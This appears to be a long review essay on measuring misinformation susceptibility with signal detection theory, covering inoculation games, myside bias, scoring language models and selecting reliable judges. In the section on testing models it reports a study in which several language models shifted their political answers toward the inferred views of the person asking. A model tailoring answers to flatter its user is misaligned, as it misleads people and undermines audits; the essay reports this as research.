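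In the game *Bad News*, the player produces fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. It takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques, such as impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. People have played *Bad News* more than a million times, and the World Health Organization and the United Nations support *Go Viral!*. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short inoculation videos about common manipulation techniques.

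Most of the original studies concluded that inoculation works. Since 2023, teams that applied signal detection theory to the data have reached opposite conclusions about whether inoculation improves discernment or just makes people more suspicious.

### The usual measure of success

Participants typically rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing the game. Some studies analysed only the false headlines. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a video experiment in which participants had to name the manipulative technique in a statement. Every statement contained one, so the experiment couldn't show whether the video also made people see manipulation where there was none.

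Better studies include true headlines and measure discernment as the mean rating of true headlines minus the mean rating of false ones. Response bias can still affect this difference, because growing suspicion usually doesn't lower both means equally. Respondent A from the first section accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones. If A's threshold rises to the neutral point and nothing else changes, A will accept 69% and 31%. Acceptance of false claims falls by 19 points and acceptance of true ones by only 15, so the difference grows from 34 to 38 points, although A is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

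Rating scales make the problem worse because a seven-point scale has six thresholds, and respondents can place them very differently. Higham and colleagues show this with three imaginary respondents who all have a d' of 1. The thresholds below are in standard deviations from the average false headline.

| Use of the scale | Thresholds | Mean, true | Mean, false | Difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
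| Whole scale | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.997 | .743 |
| Mostly low ratings | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.184 | .724 |
| Mostly 1 and 7 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.180 | .738 |

To get the first mean, start with the bell curve for true headlines, which is centred at 1. The share of the curve below the lowest threshold gets a rating of 1, the share between the first two thresholds gets a 2, and so on. Multiply each rating by its share and add up the results:

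(1 × .001) + (2 × .021) + (3 × .136) + (4 × .341) + (5 × .341) + (6 × .136) + (7 × .023) ≈ 4.50

The same calculation for false headlines gives 3.50.

The difference between the means is also the sum of the gaps between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the six thresholds. For a d' of 1, the gap is largest at the neutral point, where it is .38, and falls to .02 at the first respondent's outermost thresholds. The first respondent's six gaps add up to about 1. The third respondent sets all six thresholds close to the neutral point, so each gap is close to .38.

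The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, not on the numbers attached to them. It varies by just 0.019 across the three respondents, while the difference between means more than doubles. (Joining the points with straight lines puts all three slightly below the theoretical .760.)

If a respondent moved from the first row to the second after playing a game, their mean rating would fall by 1.94 for false headlines and 1.75 for true ones, so they would seem to have benefited. Higham and colleagues found a real case of this kind in an experiment where 1,216 people rated seven false and two true posts before and after playing *Bad News*. The AUC barely moved, from .82 to .83, while response bias shifted clearly towards "false". The original researchers had inferred better discernment because ratings of false posts fell more than ratings of true ones.

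### The 2023 reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier papers on the two games. They used 13 sets of before-and-after ratings from these papers, eight from people who had played one of the games and five from control groups, most of whom had played Tetris. For each participant, they calculated the AUC and an index of response bias that runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as c.

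Four of the experiments randomly assigned people to an inoculation game or to Tetris. The "after" values average all later sessions.

| Experiment | Players / controls | AUC, game | AUC, Tetris | Bias, game | Bias, Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 / 102 | .73 → .75 | .70 → .71 | .07 → .24 | .03 → .07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 (first) | 58 / 60 | .88 → .88 | .87 → .86 | −.16 → .14 | −.21 → −.14 |
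| *Bad News*, 2021 (second) | 54 / 56 | .74 → .77 | .71 → .71 | .05 → .20 | −.01 → .03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 151 / 235 | .86 → .89 | .84 → .86 | .05 → .21 | .08 → .11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled all 13 sets and found that the AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 among controls, a nonsignificant difference of 0.08 (p = .606). The bias index rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a significant difference of 0.41 (p = .012). They concluded that the games make people more inclined to answer "false" but do not improve discernment.

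The evidence for the shift in bias is much stronger than the evidence against an improvement in discernment. The 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.08 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a worthwhile benefit. In all four randomised experiments, the AUC changed slightly more favourably with the game than with Tetris. Participants in the *Bad News* experiments rated only two or three true headlines each, so their individual AUCs were very rough estimates, and three of those four experiments had about 100 or fewer people in each group.

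The largest study, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, did find a significant improvement, from .88 to .91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of headlines. The two true headlines were about Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union, which almost everyone knew about. One of the false headlines said that a salary dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. If the game makes people doubt whatever they are unsure of, they will lower their ratings of the false headlines but not of the well-known true ones. Even the AUC will then rise, although players have learned nothing about telling true from false.

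Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite the 2020 experiment as support for this explanation, because it used more obscure true headlines and found no significant improvement. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The AUC rose by .02 in the 2020 experiment, not much less than the .03 in the large study, and with only 96 players a change of that size had little chance of being significant.

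The shift in bias can also have two causes. Players may demand more evidence before they call a headline reliable, or they may find all headlines less plausible. Both produce the same ratings, so the bias index can't show which one occurred.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, without making participants more sceptical or more credulous overall. This contradicts both of the 2023 findings. Two of the paper's five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, had also worked on the inoculation videos.

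Simchon and colleagues preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance, and shared their data and code. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also shared their data and code but did not preregister. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes the main result as two ROC curves, with the curve for inoculated participants above the curve for controls along its whole length. If inoculation had changed only the threshold, both groups would lie on the same curve.

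A separate preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It pools data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy lessons and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives all left discrimination unchanged and raised the threshold. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without affecting the threshold.

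This is weaker evidence on inoculation than the total sample suggests. The preprint's supplement lists only 729 inoculated participants in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one. To turn ratings into "true" and "false", the researchers also treated the middle rating on scales with an odd number of points as missing, and excluded participants with missing answers. Overall, they lost 27.68% of the data. People who choose the middle rating are likely to be unsure, and training might affect them most.

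### Why the analyses disagree

The two main analyses cover different experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for papers in March 2022 and included only the two games, while Simchon and colleagues had many more participants and included videos. A small improvement could therefore be missed in the first analysis but detected in the second. This would explain the disagreement about discernment quite well, but not the disagreement about bias, because the effect on bias was clearer in the smaller set of experiments.

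The choice of headlines may explain more of the disagreement. In one experiment with two sets of headlines, *Bad News* raised the bias index from .21 to .36 on the more ambiguous set, but only from .14 to .17 on the clearer one. An average across experiments therefore depends on how many used ambiguous headlines. The two teams also use different terms for what participants had to distinguish. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham write of true and fake news, while Simchon and colleagues write of reliable and unreliable news, or credible and manipulative content. These categories overlap only partly, because an accurate post can be manipulative and a false one can be calmly worded. Training in manipulation techniques could therefore help people recognise manipulative posts without making them any better at judging truth.

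The statistical models differ as well. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate AUC for each participant, tested the averages within each experiment and then combined the results. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individual and group values together. A participant who rated only three true headlines provides little information, so the model pulls that person's estimate towards the group average. This usually makes better use of sparse data, but the results depend more on the model's assumptions.

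A Bayesian model also needs priors, which are probability distributions for the values being estimated, chosen before seeing the data. With 37,025 participants, reasonable priors are unlikely to determine the direction of the average effect. They could influence the estimate of how much the effect varies between experiments more, because there are only 33 experiments.

Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious warning signs, adding more of them won't correct it. The 2023 reanalysis used data from the same circle of researchers, so the shared source can't explain why the two analyses disagree, but it limits what either shows about misinformation in general. Stafford also cites independent experiments by Hoes and colleagues from 2024, which found more scepticism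 but no better discrimination. Even so, he thinks the new analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests a narrow benefit. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis in which one form of inoculation made people slightly better at recognising false claims that argue for delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). The same analysis found no meaningful difference in their judgements of true claims on either side, which suggests that the inoculation didn't cause general distrust.

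Inoculation probably improves discrimination a little on the kinds of headlines its developers use. It is still unsettled whether it helps with other misinformation and how much suspicion it adds. In June 2025, a few months before the reply appeared, Pfänder and Altay wrote in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that it was not yet clear whether such training helps people discriminate or only makes them more sceptical. They are working on a signal detection meta-analysis of their own.

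### Scoring a language model before and after a change

Developers face the same measurement problem when they want to know whether a new prompt or further training has improved a model's judgement. Suppose a model has a d' of 1.5 and spreads its ratings over the seven-point scale. Further training lowers its d' to 1.0 and makes it answer mostly 1 and 7, like the third respondent in Higham and colleagues' demonstration. The difference between its mean ratings of true and false claims rises from 1.49 to 2.18, which suggests a large improvement, but its AUC falls from .84 to .74, correctly showing that the model has become worse.

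If the model uses only the two extreme ratings, the AUC depends on the threshold. With a d' of 1, for example, the AUC is .69 for a neutral threshold and .62 for a threshold one standard deviation stricter. Using the model's probabilities as ratings largely avoids this problem.

The outcomes to report are the changes in d' (or AUC) and in c, both relative to a control. A control is needed because even the control groups in the human studies drifted towards "false". Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis also defines effects this way, subtracting the control group's d' and c from the treatment group's. For a prompt that warns about misinformation, the control could be an equally long prompt about something else. For extra training, it could be the same amount of training on unrelated text.

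The true and false claims should be about equally hard for the model, and there should be many of each. If the true claims are famous facts and the false ones are obscure, a change that makes the model doubt everything unfamiliar will raise its AUC, as may have happened with the 13,564 players. Using different claims before and after the change is also risky, because one set may be easier. In the *Go Viral!* experiment, both the game's players and the Tetris players had a higher AUC a week later, apparently because the follow-up headlines were easier. Without the Tetris group, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could have mistaken this for an effect of the game.

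In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng recommend checking first whether an intervention reduces acceptance of false claims, and then whether it did so by changing sensitivity, the threshold or myside bias. If people accept too many claims, whether true or false, a higher threshold may be the right remedy, as long as sensitivity doesn't fall. The same applies to a model that accepts claims too readily, but a developer who makes it stricter should also report how many true claims it now rejects.

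## Splitting susceptibility into sensitivity, threshold and myside bias

The 2023 reanalysis of the inoculation games found that players became more suspicious, but it couldn't show whether they doubted all claims a little more or mainly the ones they disliked, because the original experiments had not varied whether headlines suited the players' views. Gawronski and colleagues point out that the games could even have made people more one-sided. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews their approach, which explains belief in false claims by three quantities instead of two.

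A person may accept a falsehood because they can't tell it from a truth (low truth sensitivity, measured as d'), because they accept most claims (a low overall threshold, measured as c), or because they more readily accept claims that suit their views (myside bias). Other influences, such as digital literacy, work through one or more of these. The three can vary separately. For example, people who are more confident in their beliefs show more myside bias, but their sensitivity is no different.

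### Calculating myside bias

Myside bias is the difference between two thresholds:

myside bias = c(uncongenial claims) − c(congenial claims)

Take an invented Democrat who judges 80 headlines, 20 for each combination of truth and political slant.

| Headlines | True ones judged true | False ones judged true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democrat (congenial) | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1.09 | −0.294 |
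| Pro-Republican (uncongenial) | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.09 | +0.294 |

For the congenial headlines, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.40) is −0.25, which gives a c of −0.294. The uncongenial headlines give a c of +0.294, so the myside bias is 0.294 − (−0.294) = 0.59. This respondent believes twice as many congenial falsehoods as uncongenial ones. An analyst who ignored slant would find a hit rate of .70 and a false-alarm rate of .30, which give a c of 0 and no sign of bias.

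The respondent is equally good at telling true from false on both sides, and researchers disagree about whether such a respondent shows partisan bias. Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that partisan bias should make people less discerning about news that suits their side. The evidence showed slightly better discernment for such news, so they dismissed partisan bias as a major cause of belief in fake news. Gawronski replied in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* that discernment was the wrong measure, because favouring one's own side changes the threshold and need not change discernment. In Pennycook and Rand's own pooled data from 15,442 people, political fit raised belief by about 0.70 in standardised units, while the effect of cognitive reflection on discernment was about 0.45.

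Gawronski's definition seems better, but it describes only how people answer, not why. He grants that the gap between thresholds need not come from motivated reasoning, in which people defend cherished beliefs. Someone who has read for years that a politician is corrupt may simply find the next report of corruption more plausible.

In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments with 2,423 people. They left out the source of each statement because in many fake-news studies the true items come from reputable outlets and the false ones from dubious outlets. Participants showed a strong partisan bias in judging truth and in deciding what to share. The size of this bias was unrelated to their sensitivity to truth, and the bias predicted belief in falsehoods and willingness to share them better than sensitivity did. Roozenbeek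 and colleagues likewise concluded that myside bias and partisanship explain susceptibility better than analytical thinking does.

### Who falls for falsehoods, and why

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for traits associated with each quantity. Their first study tested 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans, all American, on political headlines. The second tested 122 supporters and 100 opponents of COVID-19 vaccines, most of them British, on claims about the vaccines. Participants completed 15 measures of personality and thinking style and then judged 80 claims true or false, with 20 per combination, as in the example above.

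| | Political headlines | Vaccine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 222 |
| Hit rate | .46 | .66 |
| False-alarm rate | .28 | .24 |
| Sensitivity: mean (SD) | 0.52 (0.49) | 1.21 (0.69) |
| Threshold: mean (SD) | 0.38 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.24) |
| Myside bias: mean (SD) | 0.66 (0.70) | 0.90 (1.04) |

In both studies, sensitivity was higher in people with more cognitive reflection (correlations of .30 and .32) and more actively open-minded thinking (.28 and .37), and lower in people who found meaningless statements profound (−.25 and −.22) or had a conspiracy mentality (−.14 and −.48). A further analysis suggested that these links largely reflect a single underlying factor, which Hubeny and colleagues call reflective open-mindedness. Narcissism was also associated with lower sensitivity, but in the vaccine study the link was no longer significant once they controlled for vaccine attitudes.

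No trait predicted the threshold in both studies. People with a conspiracy mentality had a lower threshold for political headlines (−.23) but not for vaccine claims (.06).

The results for myside bias were even more disappointing. Hubeny and colleagues had expected ten of the 15 traits to be linked to it, reasoning for example that people with high self-esteem have less need to defend their beliefs. None of the ten was reliably linked to it across the two studies. Open-minded thinking, which some psychologists define as a disposition to avoid myside bias, correlated with it at .13 in one study and −.12 in the other.

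Samples of this size will usually detect a correlation of about .18 or more, so weaker links may exist. Hubeny and colleagues also found no consistent link with age. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation* reports that the much larger analysis by Sultan and colleagues found that older adults discern better.

Sensitivity, threshold and myside bias predicted who accepted falsehoods. Because the formulas for all three use the false-alarm rate, Hubeny and colleagues calculated the quantities from half of the claims, predicted acceptance of falsehoods in the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives the regression weights from both rounds.

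| Falsehoods accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold | Myside bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, congenial | −.27, −.14 | −.67, −.49 | .14, .37 |
| Political, uncongenial | −.19, −.32 | −.55, −.64 | −.52, −.35 |
| Vaccine, congenial | −.30, −.58 | −.15, −.20 | .54, .23 |
| Vaccine, uncongenial | −.42, −.04 | −.24, −.20 | −.62, −.48 |

The weight of −.67 means that people whose threshold was one standard deviation higher accepted 0.67 standard deviations fewer congenial falsehoods than people with the same sensitivity and myside bias. Every weight except −.04 is statistically significant, so each quantity helps predict susceptibility even when the other two are known. The threshold had the largest weight for political headlines, while myside bias had the largest weight in three of the four analyses of vaccine claims. The threshold may have mattered less there partly because it varied only half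 as much between participants, which makes one standard deviation a smaller change in threshold. The weights often differ between the two rounds, so their exact values are not very reliable.

### When bias is easier to measure than ability

| | Reliability, political | Typical error | Reliability, vaccine | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .68 | 0.28 | .85 | 0.27 |
| Threshold | .91 | 0.15 | .71 | 0.13 |
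| Myside bias | .75 | 0.35 | .70 | 0.57 |

In the political study, real differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation in threshold scores but only 68% of the variation in sensitivity scores. Hubeny and colleagues could therefore rank participants more reliably by how readily they believed headlines, or by how much they favoured their own side, than by how well they told true from false. This makes good judges of truth harder to select, because chance affects sensitivity scores more than threshold or myside bias scores.

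Measurement error also weakens correlations with traits, so the true correlation between cognitive reflection and sensitivity is probably stronger than .30. Correcting for the error in both measures gives about .41. The political study measured the threshold almost without error, so poor measurement can't explain the threshold's weak correlations with other traits in that study.

Much of the difference in reliability between sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) follows from their formulas, since the random error in d' is twice that in c. The typical errors in the table, calculated by multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of 1 minus the reliability, show this ratio. In the political study, people differed about equally in sensitivity and threshold, so threshold, which had the smaller error, was more reliable. Myside bias had a larger error than either, but people also differed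 more in it.

In the vaccine study, sensitivity was the most reliable of the three measures. Measurement error for sensitivity and threshold was almost the same as before, but participants differed more in sensitivity and much less in threshold. So threshold and myside bias are not always easier to measure than sensitivity.

### Doubting uncongenial truths

*Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, from the same research group, argues more broadly that people are quite good at telling true from false. It also argues that they err more by doubting true claims that conflict with their views than by believing false claims that suit them.

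The meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay supports this. In 31 samples whose headlines varied in political slant, discernment was about the same for congenial and uncongenial news. The skepticism bias was 0.58 for uncongenial news and −0.20 for congenial news, though the latter was not significantly different from zero. The data from Hubeny and colleagues also support it. Splitting the average myside bias evenly around the overall threshold gives thresholds of roughly 0.05 for congenial political headlines and 0.71 for uncongenial ones. For vaccine claims the thresholds are about −0.30 and 0.60, so people were somewhat credulous about congenial claims but more strongly skeptical of uncongenial ones.

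The claim that people discern well is less well supported. Participants judged 71% of the vaccine claims correctly but only 59% of the political headlines, and they rejected more than half of the true political headlines. The claim also depends on how items are chosen, since people discerned less well in the three papers that drew headlines automatically from news outlets. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* describes four studies in which an algorithm picked popular misinformation within 48 hours of publication, and reports substantially higher belief. In the meta-analysis, the skepticism bias was also larger for headlines with a picture and an introductory sentence (0.56) than for plain headlines (0.23).

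The gap in thresholds between congenial and uncongenial claims is probably the more robust finding. Choosing more believable items would lower both thresholds and could turn overall doubt into overall credulity, but the gap would change little if the effect were equal for both slants.

### What a test of language models would need

To measure myside bias in a language model, a tester needs true and false claims of each political slant. Hubeny and colleagues have published their materials, but these may be in a model's training data. The claims must also be hard enough that the model gets some wrong. If it gets all 80 right, both thresholds and its myside bias will be 0, whatever its leanings. A model's tendency to answer "true" or "yes" is a common worry, but it matters less here because it shifts both thresholds about equally and mostly cancels out in the difference between them.

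It is harder to determine which claims are congenial to a model. A tester could compare its thresholds for pro-Republican and pro-Democrat claims, but the gap depends partly on the items. Suppose the threshold for pro-Republican headlines is 1.0 higher than for pro-Democrat ones among Democrats, and 0.4 lower among Republicans. If both parties are equally one-sided, each has a myside bias of 0.7, and the pro-Democrat headlines are more believable, which shifts the gap by 0.3 in both parties. A model whose threshold is 0.3 higher for the pro-Republican headlines would then show no evidence of favouring either party. Without human judgements of the same headlines, the tester might have called it left-leaning.

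Political questionnaires can be used to assign a model a side, but the results vary with the prompt. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of their political bias were often unstable. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%. Describing the asker as a progressive Democrat had a smaller effect, raising it to 85–93%. These were mostly questions of opinion, and judgements of fact may shift less.

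A tester could instead assign the model a political side and measure how its thresholds change. Using the same claims throughout would cancel out differences in how believable they are. The simplest method is to tell the model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, but this measures how well it imitates partisans. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between simulated and real survey respondents' susceptibility to misinformation. Another method is to alter the model's activations. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a direction in one model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of .945. Strengthening or removing the component along that direction changed the political slant of the model's text.

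Some existing experiments have parts of this design. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) used 40 political headlines, ten for each combination of truth and slant, and had ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, check them. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. It called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about 65%, so it accepted only 15%. These totals suggest a very high threshold, but they combine both slants, so they can't show myside bias.

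*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) gave chatbots a political side. In two experiments, conversations with these bots changed people's trust in true and false political headlines, whether or not the bot shared their politics. This shows that the bots influenced users, but measuring the bots' own myside bias would require their hit and false-alarm rates separately for headlines of each political slant.

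## Selecting good judges of truth: what studies of people show about stability

If some people are better than others at telling true claims from false ones, an organisation could test a large group, keep the top scorers and rely on their judgement. This works only if high scores reflect a lasting ability. Part of a high score is usually luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test, so people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if nothing about them has changed. The size of this effect, called regression to the mean, varies a lot between tasks.

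### Lie detection

Psychologists have studied individual differences in lie detection for decades, typically by having judges watch or listen to strangers and say who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. This hit rate of .61 and false-alarm rate of .53 give a c of about −0.18 and a d' of about 0.2, far below the d' of 1.19 for news headlines.

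In a second meta-analysis, *Individual differences in judging deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo used 247 samples to test whether a few people are excellent judges despite this low average. They estimated how much judges' scores would vary through measurement error alone and subtracted that from the observed variation. The standard deviation of real ability was less than one percentage point, and the best judges scored no higher than luck alone would produce in a group of that size. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. The outcome of a judgement depended most on how credible the speaker seemed.

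Short tests make it easy to mistake luck for skill. In the median experiment of the 2006 collection, each judge made only 16 judgements. If everyone has a 54% chance of being right each time, scores on 16 judgements will have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and the top 10% of judges will average about 76% by luck alone. The same people will average about 54% on the next test, even if real ability varies by a percentage point.

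One reason for the lack of good judges may be that there is little for them to notice. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared two explanations, that people rely on the wrong signs and that liars give few valid ones, and found more support for the second. When the material contains so little information, even a talented judge can't do much better than anyone else. Experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers, detectives and judges are no more accurate than students.

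O'Sullivan and Ekman reported in 2004 that they had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection among more than 12,000 people. Candidates first had to get at least nine out of ten right on a test with videos of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. They then took two more ten-item tests and had to get at least eight right on at least one of them.

Bond and Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the result. A rough calculation supports them. Someone with a 54% chance of being right on each item has a 2% chance of passing the first test, so about 240 of 12,000 ordinary people would pass. Each of those has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right on at least one of the other two tests, so about 41 people would qualify as wizards by luck alone. O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented the selection procedure, and pointed to patterns in the experts' errors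 that she thought luck couldn't produce. Evidence that the 29 wizards were skilled would have to come from new tests, without counting the scores that identified them, though the calculation doesn't prove that all of them were lucky.

### Choosing a crowd of fact-checkers

Headlines should be more promising, because people do differ in how well they judge them. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups of ordinary people could do some of the work of professional fact-checkers. The study used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and first sentences.

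The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at .62 on average. When the participants could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them correlated at .58 with the average professional rating. With 22 participants, the correlation was .66, significantly higher than the agreement among the professionals. A crowd of 26 had an AUC of .86 for distinguishing articles that most of the professionals called true from the rest.

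Allen and colleagues then formed crowds of 26 from people who scored above the median on the Cognitive Reflection Test or on political knowledge. These crowds agreed with the professionals significantly more than crowds of low scorers did, but not significantly more than an ordinary, politically balanced crowd of the same size (p = .74 for reflection and .57 for knowledge). In a large crowd, individual errors mostly cancel out, so replacing the lower-scoring half helps little.

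Crowds of high scorers matched the agreement among professionals with roughly half as many members as unselected crowds. At the study's rates of pay, ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article, so halving the crowd would save about 45 cents per article, minus the cost of the screening test. That could be worthwhile for a company that checks thousands of articles, but selection reduces cost more than it improves accuracy.

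Other crowd studies have found that cognitive reflection is a weak guide to who judges well. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), about 600 American workers used a search engine to judge statements by American and Australian politicians. Their scores on the reflection test correlated with discernment at .13 for the American statements, .11 for the Australian ones and .15 overall. At the overall correlation, the most reflective 10% of workers would average only 0.27 standard deviations above the mean in measured discernment. The real relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the discernment scores were very rough. Each worker judged only nine statements, and the analysis left out those of intermediate truth.

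A researcher can give reflective people's ratings more weight instead of excluding anyone. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues tried this in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) with 200 workers and the same political statements. They gave workers who answered every reflection question correctly twice the weight of those who answered none correctly. The weighted averages agreed with the experts no better than the unweighted ones. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports the same outcome for statements about COVID-19, where reflection scores were not significantly related to the quality of workers' judgements. These are fairly weak tests, since a two-to-one weight changes an average of ten ratings only slightly.

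Removing people who aren't trying may well improve a crowd more than a test of reflection would. The COVID-19 study recruited four batches of workers at different times, and their average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first batch to 140 in the fourth. Soprano inspected the answers to the statements that workers most often got wrong. The share of these answers that were noise, with an irrelevant web link and an explanation that didn't support the rating, rose from about 15% in the first batch to about 75% in the fourth. Workers who returned for a later batch were mostly as good as the newcomers or better, and took more time, but they had chosen to come back, so this doesn't show that high scorers stay good.

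### Two cases where selection worked

Selection has worked much better in some tasks close to truth discernment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Four of their first five annotators rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, and did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-written text daily and got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did well too.

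The five experienced annotators detected 92.7% of the AI-written articles in the first round and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d' of about 3.3. For the other four annotators, d' was about 0.1. A difference this large is hard to attribute to luck, especially with 60 articles per person. Russell and colleagues also avoided the wizards' problem in recruitment by forming a hypothesis from one high scorer and testing it on new people. Over five rounds with different articles, the five experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

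One of the experts did not stay good, however. The table gives the share of AI-written articles that this annotator detected in each round.

| Source of the AI-written articles | Detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 93.3% |
| o1-pro | 16.7% |
| o1-pro, told to write more like a human | 0% |

The annotator had relied too much on signs of informality, which didn't work for o1-pro's articles. This weakness hadn't shown in three good rounds with 90 AI-written articles. All these models date from 2024, so the experts' skill may not extend to current ones. High stability on one kind of material doesn't guarantee good judgement on another, which is a reason to choose several judges who look for different things.

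The other success comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that individual accuracy correlated at about .65 from one year to the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year.

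These two figures are hard to explain by ability alone. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is .65, only about 27% of those in the top 2% one year would stay there the next. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference, because members shared information and challenged one another's reasoning. The 70% may therefore reflect both the selection of good forecasters and the benefit of working with good colleagues.

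Forecasting also has advantages over a short headline test. Forecasters answer many questions over a year, update their answers, and eventually learn what happened. People often do well on ten headlines by luck, but they are much less likely to do so over a year of forecasts.

### Are some people more easily swayed by repetition?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Researchers disagree about whether some people are consistently more prone to it than others. If some are, one could identify them and perhaps help them.

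The truth effect is a different trait from discernment. In a typical experiment, people see some statements and, after a delay, rate them along with new ones. Each person's score is their average rating of repeated statements minus their average rating of new ones, whether or not the statements are true. Someone with a score of zero may therefore be unable to tell true from false at all. The dispute over the truth effect is still useful here because much of it concerns how many judgements are needed to measure a person.

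Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested the same people twice. In their first experiment, 166 German speakers sorted 20 trivia statements by topic, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and then rated those statements along with 20 new ones. The experiment used statements that few people would be sure about, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon". About a week later, the participants repeated the procedure with different statements. In this and a second experiment, a person's truth effect in one session barely predicted their effect in the next. Calio and colleagues think the measure was probably far too unreliable to reveal stable differences, if there are any.

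De keersmaecker and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*. They collected 108,600 judgements from 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the United Kingdom, in five sessions over 33 days. Each person made 200 judgements, about 40 per session. People differed consistently in how much repetition affected them. The effect was close to zero for many people and large for relatively few.

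The number of judgements could explain much of the disagreement. A test with k times as many items has a reliability of

r_k = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used for more than a century. It works because real differences between people accumulate with every item, while random errors partly cancel. If you add up k equivalent tests, the variance due to real differences grows by k² and the variance due to error only by k. The formula assumes that the added items are similar to the old ones and that people don't change in the meantime.

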